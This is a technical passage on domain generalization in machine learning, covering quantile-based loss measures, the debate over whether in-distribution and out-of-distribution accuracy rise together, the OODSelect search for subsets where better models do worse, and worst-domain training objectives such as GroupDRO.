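Eastwood and colleagues object to worst-case measures for a different reason. They argue that the worst possible domain is unlikely to occur in practice and that preparing for it makes classifiers too conservative, while a good average can hide failure in many domains. They propose a measure in between. Suppose that new domains are random draws from some population, and let $R_d(f)$ be the expected loss of classifier $f$ in domain $d$. The $\alpha$-quantile of the loss is

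$$Q_\alpha(f)=\min\big\{t:\;P\big(R_d(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}$$

If the 90% quantile of a classifier's loss across domains is 2, its loss is at most 2 in at least 90% of domains. Setting the quantile level $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives the median loss, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-case loss, excluding domains with zero probability.

The same definition can be applied to error rates. Suppose that 95% of future domains resemble the first domain of ColoredMNIST, where colour and label agree 90% of the time, and 5% resemble the reversed one. At $\alpha=0.9$, the colour rule has an error rate of 10% and the shape rule 25%, so colour is better. At $\alpha=0.99$, the colour rule's error rate is 90%, so shape is better. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means deciding how rare a reversal has to be before one accepts the risk.

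Eastwood and colleagues tested the measure on iWildCam, a collection of photographs of 182 wildlife species taken by automatic cameras. Each camera is a domain, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. The table compares the losses from average-loss training and invariant risk minimization, where lower is better.

| Loss over the test cameras | Average-loss training | Invariant risk minimization |
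|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.31 | 1.53 |
| Median | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| 75% quantile | 2.25 | 1.86 |
| 90% quantile | 2.73 | 2.36 |
| 99% quantile | 4.99 | 6.95 |
| Worst camera | 5.25 | 7.46 |

Average-loss training does better on the mean and on the worst camera, so it would look strictly better if only those two numbers were reported. Invariant risk minimization does better at the 75% and 90% quantiles, which describe difficult but not extreme cameras. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that real progress probably went unnoticed in earlier comparisons of domain generalization methods because results were averaged. Their evidence comes from datasets with many test domains. They could not check the claim on PACS or VLCS, whose four domains are too few for meaningful quantiles.

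The measure also ignores how badly a classifier does in the excluded domains, so at $\alpha=0.9$ one that fails completely in the worst 5% of domains can score the same as one that does fairly well there. The quantile can be read as a probability only if the training and test domains are independent draws from the same population. Eastwood and colleagues say this is rarely true, since hospitals, for instance, share funders and suppliers. They suggest collecting data to fit the assumption, for example from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals before using a system in every US hospital.

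The objection to worst cases is strongest for constructed tests such as the regrouped PACS, where nobody knows how often a complete reversal would occur. It is weaker for the lowest score on a natural benchmark, because every domain in that benchmark exists. Because the benchmark has so few domains, its lowest score can even be too optimistic. If 10% of all domains contained a reversal, four randomly chosen test domains would include one only 34% of the time. It would take 29 random test domains to be 95% sure that the highest observed loss reached the true 90% quantile.

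## Do the standard benchmarks contain reversed correlations?

How much the worst case matters depends on how often reversals occur outside constructed tests. Many researchers have inferred from benchmark results that they are rare. The inference compares a model's in-distribution accuracy, on fresh images from the training domains, with its out-of-distribution accuracy, on images from other domains:

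1. Models that rely more on a harmful shortcut should have higher in-distribution accuracy and lower out-of-distribution accuracy.
2. On most benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy.
3. Harmful shortcuts are therefore rare in practice.

### Accuracy on the line

The second premise comes mainly from John Miller and colleagues, who named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other. Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $A$ with $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so differences near 100% are stretched out. Accuracy on the line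 means that, across many models,

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}})+b,\qquad a>0$$

The fit was often very close. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS. Training for longer or on more images moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

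One exception was Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumour tissue in images from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals were between about 50% and 95% accurate on images from a new hospital.

The simple theory that Miller and colleagues offer for the line largely assumes a harmless shift, and they did not conclude that shortcuts are rare. In their model, images of the two classes form two round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. A new domain multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and the width of each cloud by $\gamma$, and moves the clouds in a random direction. The slope of the line is $\alpha/\gamma$. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to about 91.9%.

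The random movement hardly matters, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. A reversed shortcut, however, moves the data along a direction the classifier does use. Miller and colleagues note that the line can fail to hold if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the models.

### Falling trends and how studies can miss them

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the pattern much more widely in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022). They fine-tuned over 31,000 pretrained networks and compared accuracies on 172 pairs of training and test datasets. The accuracies fell on a clear line for only some of the pairs. The table gives one example of each pattern they saw.

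| Training domain | Test domain | Pattern across networks |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clipart | DomainNet sketches | Both accuracies rise together |
| PACS sketches | PACS photographs | Similar accuracy on sketches, very different accuracy on photographs |
| DomainNet infographics | DomainNet quick drawings | Accuracy on the drawings is always very low |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | Terra Incognita, location 38 | No clear trend |

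They never saw a falling trend, in which better in-distribution accuracy systematically went with worse out-of-distribution accuracy. This supports the second premise less strongly than a universal line would, but it still seems to favour the conclusion.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that such studies missed inverse correlations because their models were too alike. For their main experiment, on Camelyon17, they took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each, from ten new starting points and for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the networks, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the training hospitals and lowered it on the new hospital.

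To cover a wider range, they also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty on classifiers that respond to the same features. If $h$ is the list of features for an image and $g_i(h)$ is the score that classifier $i$ gives its preferred label, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{images}}\;\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Each gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ measures how strongly the score responds to each feature, so the penalty is smallest when the classifiers depend on different features. In plots of these classifiers, out-of-distribution accuracy first rises with in-distribution accuracy and then clearly falls.

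Teney and colleagues then checked what a narrower study would have found by keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. The falling trend disappeared, and the points formed a vertical strip like the one for PACS in the table above. Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy has the same effect. Lynch and colleagues, for example, reported no correlation between the two accuracies on Spawrious, but every method they compared had an in-distribution accuracy of 98% to 99%. A similar objection applies to Wenzel and colleagues, who used an initial search to narrow the learning rate and training length to four combinations that included the best performers.

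Teney and colleagues found falling trends on four of the five other datasets they tried. One was WildTime-arXiv, where a language model sorts scientific abstracts into 172 categories and the test abstracts come from a different period. Another was Waterbirds, where they measured worst-group accuracy instead of out-of-distribution accuracy.

These results disprove the claim that falling trends occur only in artificial cases, but we can infer little from them about how common such trends are, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. The trend on Camelyon17 is hard to see for some of the ten networks. It also doesn't prove that the link between staining and tumours reversed at the new hospital, since most of the plotted accuracies there are well above 50%. The same decline could occur if the link only weakened.

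### When a new domain exposes the shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) object to the benchmarks themselves. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that most benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would make a shortcut harmful. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the test domain. Three of these researchers had already argued, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that a reliable test requires the spurious correlation to be reversed or much weaker in the test domain.

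A small example shows how much weaker. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An object feature equals $y$ plus standard normal noise in every domain. A background feature equals $r\,y$ plus independent noise of the same size, where $r$ is 1 in the training domains and may differ elsewhere. A classifier adds the object feature to $w$ times the background feature and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

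$$A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+w\,r}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right)$$

In the training domains, the best weight on the background is $w=1$. The table compares the classifier with this weight to one that ignores the background and one that gives it half as much weight.

| Weight on background | Training domains ($r=1$) | New domain, $r=0.5$ | $r=0.3$ | $r=0$ | $r=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
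| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 84.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 82.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

When $r$ is 0.5, the link between background and label has lost half its strength, yet the classifier with full reliance still beats the one that ignores the background. A benchmark with this test domain would favour the shortcut. Full reliance becomes harmful only when $r$ falls below $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41. In general, a weight of $w$ is harmful when

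$$r<\frac{\sqrt{1+w^2}-1}{w}$$

For small $w$ the right side is close to $w/2$, so relying slightly on the background lowers accuracy only if the link almost vanishes or reverses. At $r=0.3$, moderate reliance raises accuracy, but full reliance lowers it. If several classifiers differed only in $w$, their out-of-distribution accuracy would rise and then fall as their in-distribution accuracy improved, much as in the Camelyon17 plots, even though the link has not reversed.

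Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their condition. In the example above, that is true only if the models differ in how much they rely on the background. Suppose instead that all of them use $w=1$ but some extract both features less cleanly, which multiplies the fraction inside $\Phi$ by a factor below 1. At $r=0$, a model with 92.1% in-distribution accuracy gets 76.0% in the new domain, and one with 76.0% gets 63.8%. On the probit scale, all such models lie exactly on a line with slope 0.5. Yet each would do better in the new domain if it ignored the background. The first model would get 84.1% instead of 76.0%, and the second would get 69.1% instead of 63.8%.

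The argument that shortcuts are rare therefore fails at its first premise. Models that differ mostly in general quality can show a rising line even when a shortcut harms all of them. For the same reason, a rising line alone can't prove that a benchmark is misspecified.

Experiments also show that a spurious correlation need not produce a falling trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which the region of the world was correlated with the label, and tested them on the original benchmark. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together. They moved in opposite directions only when the training labels had a noise rate of 50% and the networks were trained until they had memorized every label. If training stopped earlier, the trend was positive. On a version of ColoredMNIST whose test data had a weaker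 link between colour and label, the trend was also positive with little label noise and negative with a lot.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to memorization. To fit a wrong label, a classifier has to give weight to features unrelated to the class, and a shift in those features then causes errors. More data doesn't solve the problem, because a larger training set with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels to memorize.

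### The benchmarks one by one

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They consider only a few well specified. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, and the team also analyzed text from Civil Comments, a set of 2 million reader comments from news sites.

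Other studies report results for many of the same datasets by name. In the broadest, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per benchmark. They found a positive correlation on every benchmark's full held-out set, but a negative one on some subsets of the images.

| Dataset | Test data | Trend across models | Study |
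|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Sketches | Rising | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| VLCS | LabelMe | Rising | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| Terra Incognita | Location 46 | Rising (correlation 0.89) | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| DomainNet | Sketches, after training on clipart | Rising | Wenzel and colleagues |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years | Rising (98% of variance) | Miller and colleagues |
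| iWildCam-WILDS | New cameras | Rising (88% of variance for pretrained models, 54% for others) | Miller and colleagues |
| Civil Comments | Other demographic groups | Rising | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | No precise trend | Miller and colleagues |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | Rising, then falling | Teney and colleagues |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | Rising | Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues |

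"Rising" covers both weak and strong correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance. The three results for Camelyon17 also show that the conclusion about a dataset depends on which models the researchers train.

By this evidence, Camelyon17 is the only dataset in the table with a measured falling trend. Waterbirds and WildTime-arXiv also have one, but they belong to neither of the two collections. ColoredMNIST, which is part of DomainBed, passes by construction when the domain with 10% colour agreement is held out.

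Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues attribute the strong results of average-loss training on many benchmarks to the absence of reversed correlations. That may well be right for the natural photographs, but ColoredMNIST, which does contain a reversal, complicates the claim. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, invariant risk minimization also failed on the reversed domain of ColoredMNIST when validation data came from the training domains. Testing on a reversal can therefore reveal a better method only if one exists and the selection rule can identify it.

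Even a dataset with a planted shortcut can be a weak test. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* includes a version of ColoredMNIST on which average-loss training reached 69.0% out-of-distribution accuracy with 500 training images, compared with 82.0% for a network trained on grey digits. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0% and 93.0%, so most of the gap closed without any special method.

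### Ordinary PACS and VLCS

In Salaudeen and Koyejo's regrouped version of PACS, style determined the label of every painting and cartoon. The class counts of the original benchmark show that style is a much weaker predictor there. Without knowing the style, the best guess for a random PACS image is "dog", which is right 17.3% of the time. With the style known, the best guesses are "person" for photographs and paintings, "elephant" for cartoons and "horse" for sketches, and these are right 21.6% of the time overall. Knowing the style therefore makes the best guess about 4 percentage points more accurate. In VLCS, knowing the source does not make the best guess more accurate, because it is "person" in all four collections.

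Holding out a whole style also leaves no correlation between style and label to reverse, so PACS has mainly diversity shift. The label frequencies do change. Houses make up 14.2% of the three training domains and 2.0% of the sketches, so a network that has learned the training frequencies will predict houses somewhat too often. This lowers accuracy but cannot push it below chance the way a reversed style rule did.

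The counts cover only style and source as a whole. A narrower feature could still be correlated with different labels in different domains. Streets, for example, may appear with cars in one VLCS collection and with people in another. The counts cannot rule this out, because nobody has labelled the images for every such feature. But average-loss training reached 79.1% accuracy on the PACS sketches and 63.3% on LabelMe, its worst VLCS domain, so any reversed correlations in these folds were too weak, or affected too few images, to dominate the result.

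Testing on ordinary PACS can still reveal features that stop working in an unfamiliar style. The networks that Wenzel and colleagues trained only on sketches had nearly the same accuracy as one another on new sketches but very different accuracies on photographs. They must have learned different features that all worked well enough on sketches, but only some of which worked on photographs. However, a high score on ordinary PACS is little evidence that a classifier would stay accurate if a correlation reversed.

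*NICO++* (2023) compares benchmarks by how much the images change between domains and how much the relationship between image and label changes. It presents its own dataset as superior because the images change a lot while that relationship changes little. This design is sensible for testing classifiers in unfamiliar contexts, but it tends to leave out cases in which a shortcut learned in training predicts the wrong label.

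### Correlations that hold in every real domain

One could accept all of this and still think the benchmarks are right and the worry is exaggerated. If a correlation persists in photographs from many real sources, using it helps a classifier, and calling it spurious makes no practical difference. Wenzel and colleagues come close to this view. They allow that trade-offs between the two accuracies may exist, but suspect they are uncommon in test sets not designed to be adversarial. They also warn against drawing general conclusions from test sets built to make models fail, and advise practitioners to focus on in-distribution accuracy.

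The reply is partly correct. Under the definition used so far, a link counts as spurious if it differs at all between domains. Yet in the two-feature example, a link at half strength was still worth using, and a classifier that ignored the background would have scored 2.7 percentage points lower than one that used it moderately. Someone who expects only domains like those in the benchmark has little reason to accept that loss.

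A correlation's stability across a benchmark's domains is good evidence that it will hold in use only if those domains include the kinds of change the classifier will encounter there. Stanford HAI describes a model trained to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. The patients who most need the diagnosis don't yet have one. The same correlation probably exists in most hospitals' archives, so holding out one hospital at a time would not expose the problem.

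*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates prediction tasks in which a feature $X$ is only sometimes worth keeping. Keeping $X$ gave smaller errors when the shift affected a different variable, while dropping it was better under large shifts in $X$ itself. In some of the simulations, both shifts changed the observed features in exactly the same way, so unlabelled data from the new domain could not show which choice was right. It is therefore not safe to always keep $X$ or always drop it, and choosing between them requires knowing or assuming which kind of shift will occur.

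*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows how much the ranking of methods can depend on that assumption. It compares average-loss training with invariant risk minimization on text, using three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut. Average-loss training was more accurate in-distribution in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the shortcut was inverted in the test data, invariant risk minimization was more accurate in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Because these reversals were constructed in text, the results do not show how often natural image domains contain them. The results do match the pattern that the first premise predicts, and choosing a method by in-distribution accuracy alone would have selected the one that was less accurate on the inverted test data in all nine combinations.

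Wenzel and colleagues' own data also qualify the advice to concentrate on in-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy predicted out-of-distribution accuracy better than any other measure available from a single dataset, but accuracy on additional held-out domains predicted it even better.

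## Failures hidden inside one held-out domain

Even when a classifier is tested on more held-out domains, each score is still an average over hundreds or thousands of images, which can hide poor performance on some of them. In medical imaging, this problem is called *hidden stratification*. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers several visibly different kinds of tumour. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. If models rely on a shortcut, those with higher in-distribution accuracy may do worse on some subset of a domain, even though they do better on the domain as a whole.

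### Two models and two subsets

Suppose a held-out domain has 1,000 images. In 750 of them the background goes with the same label as in training, and in the other 250 it goes with a different label. Model B has higher in-distribution accuracy than model A, partly because it relies more on the background.

| Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh images from the training domains | 80% | 90% |
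| 750 held-out images with the usual background | 70% | 90% |
| 250 held-out images with a misleading background | 60% | 40% |
| All 1,000 held-out images | 67.5% | 77.5% |

B is 10 points ahead on the whole domain and 20 points behind on a quarter of it. In general, let $q$ be the subset's share of the domain, $l$ the number of points the better model loses on the subset, and $g$ the number it gains on the rest. It stays ahead overall as long as

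$$(1-q)\,g>q\,l,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<\frac{g}{g+l}$$

With $g$ and $l$ both at 20 points, the subset could make up almost half of the domain without changing which model looks better.

Finding such a subset for two models proves little, because any two models that make different mistakes have one. If the errors of A and B were independent, A would be right and B wrong on about 15% of the held-out images, and on those images A would score 100% and B 0%. Real models agree more often than their accuracies imply, and Mania and Sra use this to explain accuracy on the line in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020). A subset is interesting only if the falling trend holds across many models, including models that were not used to choose the images.

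In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) followed single images through training and found some that networks got wrong more often as their overall accuracy improved. From these they built CIFAR-10-Neg, a test set of 1,000 small photographs. For networks trained from scratch, as accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 points.

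### How OODSelect searches for a subset

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to look for such subsets in the standard benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the usual training domains. Salaudeen and colleagues used more than 35 network designs and varied the pretraining and the training settings.
2. Measure each model's in-distribution accuracy and convert it to the probit scale.
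3. Record which held-out images each model classifies correctly.
4. Fix a subset size $S$ and search for the $S$ images on which accuracy falls most consistently as in-distribution accuracy rises.
5. Measure the trend on these images again, using models that the search did not use.

Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ classifies held-out image $j$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $s_j$ be 1 if image $j$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of model $i$ on the subset is

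$$A_i(s)=\frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Let $u$ be the list of the models' in-distribution accuracies and $v(s)$ the list of their accuracies on the subset, both on the probit scale. With $d$ held-out images, the search tries to solve

$$\min_{s\in\{0,1\}^d}\operatorname{corr}\big(u,\,v(s)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j s_j=S$$

There are more than $10^{400}$ ways to choose 250 of the 3,929 PACS sketches, so nobody can try them all. Adding the best image one at a time is unreliable too, because the effect of an image depends on which others are already in the subset. OODSelect therefore lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that an image can be partly selected, and replaces the fixed size with a penalty:

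$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\operatorname{corr}\big(u,\,v(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Gradient descent can then adjust all the $s_j$ together, while the penalty, with weight $\lambda$, keeps their sum close to $S$. This finds a good subset but not necessarily the best one. On one dataset the correlation was −0.90 for 20 images, +0.40 for 50 and −0.58 for 100, which suggests that the search sometimes misses the best subset. Larger subsets than the reported ones may therefore exist.

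### How large the subsets are

Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the search at many subset sizes and reported the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The shares below are recalculated from the image counts.

| Held-out domain | Models | Images | Largest subset | Correlation on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 |
| VLCS: LabelMe | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 |
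| Terra Incognita: location 46 | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 |
| Camelyon17: hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 |
| Camelyon17: hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 |
| Civil Comments (text) | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 |

In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. This claim is stronger than the results support, because a negative correlation is only a tendency across models, and a weak one for VLCS. The correlation also doesn't show how many points of accuracy are lost.

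The size of a subset also overstates how many images mislead the better models, because accuracy on the subset is an average. In the example with two models, B would still be slightly behind on a subset made of the 250 misleading images and 240 ordinary ones. That subset covers 49% of the domain, although the background is misleading in only 25% of it. Any number of images that every model gets right could also be added, since they don't change which model is ahead. The chest X-ray subset may well contain many images of both kinds. Its correlation is −0.99 at 30,000 images and weakens to −0.46 at 55,000. Better models therefore tend to have lower average accuracy on these 55,000 X-rays, but they don't do worse on every image.

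### Bobcats in the dark

Terra Incognita shows roughly what the selected images look like. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, assembled the original collection from camera traps in the American Southwest. A camera trap stays in one place and takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it, so its pictures share nearly the same background and no photographer chooses the view.

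Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from ten locations. It misclassified 19% of new animal pictures from those locations and 41% of the pictures from nine other locations. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Unfamiliar scenery therefore explains part of the difficulty but probably not all of it. The version of this dataset used as a domain generalization benchmark has 24,788 images of ten kinds of animal from four locations, according to Qiao and Low.

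Salaudeen and colleagues held out location 46 and published a few example images from their OODSelect search. The images that OODSelect left out resemble the training data, with bobcats in daylight near the centre of the frame. In the selected images, the bobcats are partly hidden or photographed in infrared. Salaudeen and colleagues mention daylight as a possible spurious feature.

That is plausible, because some cameras use infrared at night and others a white flash, and each location has its own mix of species. A network could learn that a certain kind of night picture usually shows a certain animal, which might not be true at the next location. But Beery and colleagues also list poor light and obstructed views among the things that make camera-trap pictures hard even for people, so the same bobcats could appear in a collection of pictures that are merely difficult.

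### Three-quarters of the chest X-rays

Salaudeen and colleagues trained models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding. They used four public collections for training and held out MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution. Images without an abnormal finding make up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the whole domain, so a change in label proportions does not explain the falling trend.

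Unlike most of the other datasets, this one includes patient information. The subset differed significantly from the whole domain in sex, race, the presence of support devices such as tubes, and "Pleural Other" (some conditions of the lining around the lungs). The share with "Pleural Other" was 68% in the subset and 61% overall. These figures can hardly refer to all the images, because 68% with a pleural condition and 39% with no finding add up to more than 100%. They may cover only the X-rays for which the condition was recorded as present or absent.

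Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and central part of the chest). The higher share of such patients in the subset is indirect evidence. A direct test would compare the models on all patients with each condition. The difference in support devices suggests that the models may have relied on these devices, like the earlier network that detected chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, but nobody has shown this.

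*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging do not always match the information developers have, such as patient records. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays by how their signal is divided between coarse and fine detail, then measured a classifier's performance in each group. Performance varied more across these groups than across random groups with the same sizes and label proportions, in some cases almost twice as much. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the variation. They formed the groups without looking at the classifier's errors, so the variation cannot have come from searching for failures. However, they did not test whether classifiers that were better overall did worse in any group.

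### Could the search have created the pattern?

With so many possible subsets, a search can find a falling trend in almost any fixed set of models by exploiting chance patterns in their errors. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models at random, using 60% for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% to measure the reported correlations. For PACS, that leaves about 560 models for the final test. Chance patterns in one set of models should not recur in another, so the split addresses the simplest version of the problem. However, both stages use the same images, so the test does not show that the trend would hold for new pictures from the same domain.

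Dividing the models at random can still put closely related ones, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, in both the search and the final test. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each model family kept to one side, for example with ResNets in the search and vision transformers in the final test. The strength of the correlations changed, but they report the same conclusions. The example they show is the chest X-rays, where the effect was already strongest.

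They also compared each subset with sets of the same size, made up of either random images or the images that models misclassified most often. The table gives the correlations at the sizes reported above. The last column uses only the models' rank order, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Held-out domain | Selected images | Random images | Most misclassified images | Selected images, by rank |
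|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: sketches | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| VLCS: LabelMe | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita: location 46 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| Chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon17: hospital 4 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17: hospital 5 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Civil Comments | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.73 |

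The random images show that a smaller sample alone does not turn a rising trend into a falling one. The most misclassified images address a more serious possibility, that the search collects wrong or ambiguous labels. Suppose a VLCS picture has the wrong label, and a model's mistakes are spread evenly over the four incorrect classes. A model that recognizes 60% of objects will match the wrong label 10% of the time, and one that recognizes 90% will match it 2.5% of the time. Measured accuracy therefore falls as models improve, even without a shortcut, and this also happens with new models.

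Kaplun and colleagues describe a similar case, an ambiguous picture of a Dalmatian with a football. Only the more accurate networks detected the ball, which drew them away from the label "Dalmatian". To remove such images from CIFAR-10-Neg, Kaplun and colleagues kept only the images that a strong pretrained model classified correctly. VLCS was not filtered this way in this test, and *Noise-Aware Generalization* (Wang, Liu and Plummer, 2025) uses it as an example of a real dataset with noisy labels.

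For the chest X-rays, Civil Comments and hospital 4, the selected images behave very differently from the most misclassified ones, so general difficulty is a poor explanation. The contrast is much weaker for VLCS and Terra Incognita, where the two correlations differ by less than 0.2 and each has a margin of error of about that size. For Terra Incognita, the contrast is clearer at 1,000 images, where the correlation is −0.77 for the selected images and −0.24 for the most misclassified. At the smallest sizes, the comparison is often uninformative because many correlations for the most misclassified images are exactly zero. Probably no model classified any of those images correctly, which leaves no differences between models to correlate.

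Two further results, on the PACS sketches and at hospital 5, are weaker because their rank correlations are positive. A minority of extreme models probably produced the negative values. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that the PACS subset may be too small or noisy to be informative. The class counts of ordinary PACS also gave little reason to expect a strong reversed correlation.

The controls make it hard to argue that models differ only in general quality. Kaplun and colleagues prove that, in several simplified theories of learning, a better model never does worse on any image. A trend of better models doing worse on some images contradicts those theories if it recurs in new models, whatever its cause.

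### Which feature misleads the models?

OODSelect returns a list of images without an explanation, so Salaudeen and colleagues tried to produce one automatically. One model wrote captions for 200 selected images and 200 training images, a second proposed phrases that fit the selected images better than the training images, and a third scored how well each phrase matched the images.

The results were weak. For Terra Incognita, the phrases included "motion blur" and "frost", which are at least plausible. For the PACS sketches, they included "extreme weather conditions". For VLCS, which consists of ordinary photographs, they included "x-ray or radiographic". The captioning model's published instructions for VLCS are to describe tissue and staining in a histopathology image, which is probably a copying error and may explain the x-ray phrase.

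Even an accurate phrase would not have been enough to identify a shortcut. The procedure compared selected images with training images, so a phrase could describe the whole held-out domain and not just the selected images. A shortcut also involves a label, so researchers would have to show that blur, for instance, went with one animal in training and another at location 46. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the phrases do not capture such links. They add that some features may be impossible to put into words, since networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have not been able to see.

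The models' wrong answers might also help identify a shortcut. In Spawrious, models confused dachshunds with Labradors, which suggested that snow was the misleading feature. If the better Terra Incognita models labelled infrared bobcats as an animal that often appeared in infrared at the training locations, that would be good evidence of a shortcut. Researchers could also remove the suspected feature, for example by converting every picture to greyscale before training, and check whether the falling trend disappears.

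Salaudeen and colleagues have released their subsets and recommend using the large ones as additional tests. Their approach requires labelled images from the held-out domain and a large collection of trained models, but unlike worst-group accuracy, it does not require anyone to name the spurious feature in advance. A high score on a subset is not enough, because the search chose images on which weaker models tend to do better, so they call for methods that improve accuracy on both the subset and the whole domain.

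## Training methods that aim at the worst domain

Most methods for improving accuracy on the worst domain keep the network but replace the average training loss with an objective that should be lower for a stable rule than for a shortcut. ColoredMNIST is a good test of this because its features are known and the losses are easy to calculate. In the hard fold, colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three.

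### Four objectives and two training domains

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the loss on the worst mixture of the training domains. If $R_d(f)$ is the loss of classifier $f$ in domain $d$, the objective is

$$\min_f\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{d=1}^{S} q_d\,R_d(f),\qquad q_d\ge 0,\quad \sum_d q_d=1$$

The worst mixture puts all its weight on the domain with the highest loss, but in practice the weights change gradually. After each step, the algorithm multiplies each domain's weight $q_d$ by $e^{\eta R_d(f)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $R_d(f)$ is the loss on domain $d$, and then rescales the weights to sum to one.

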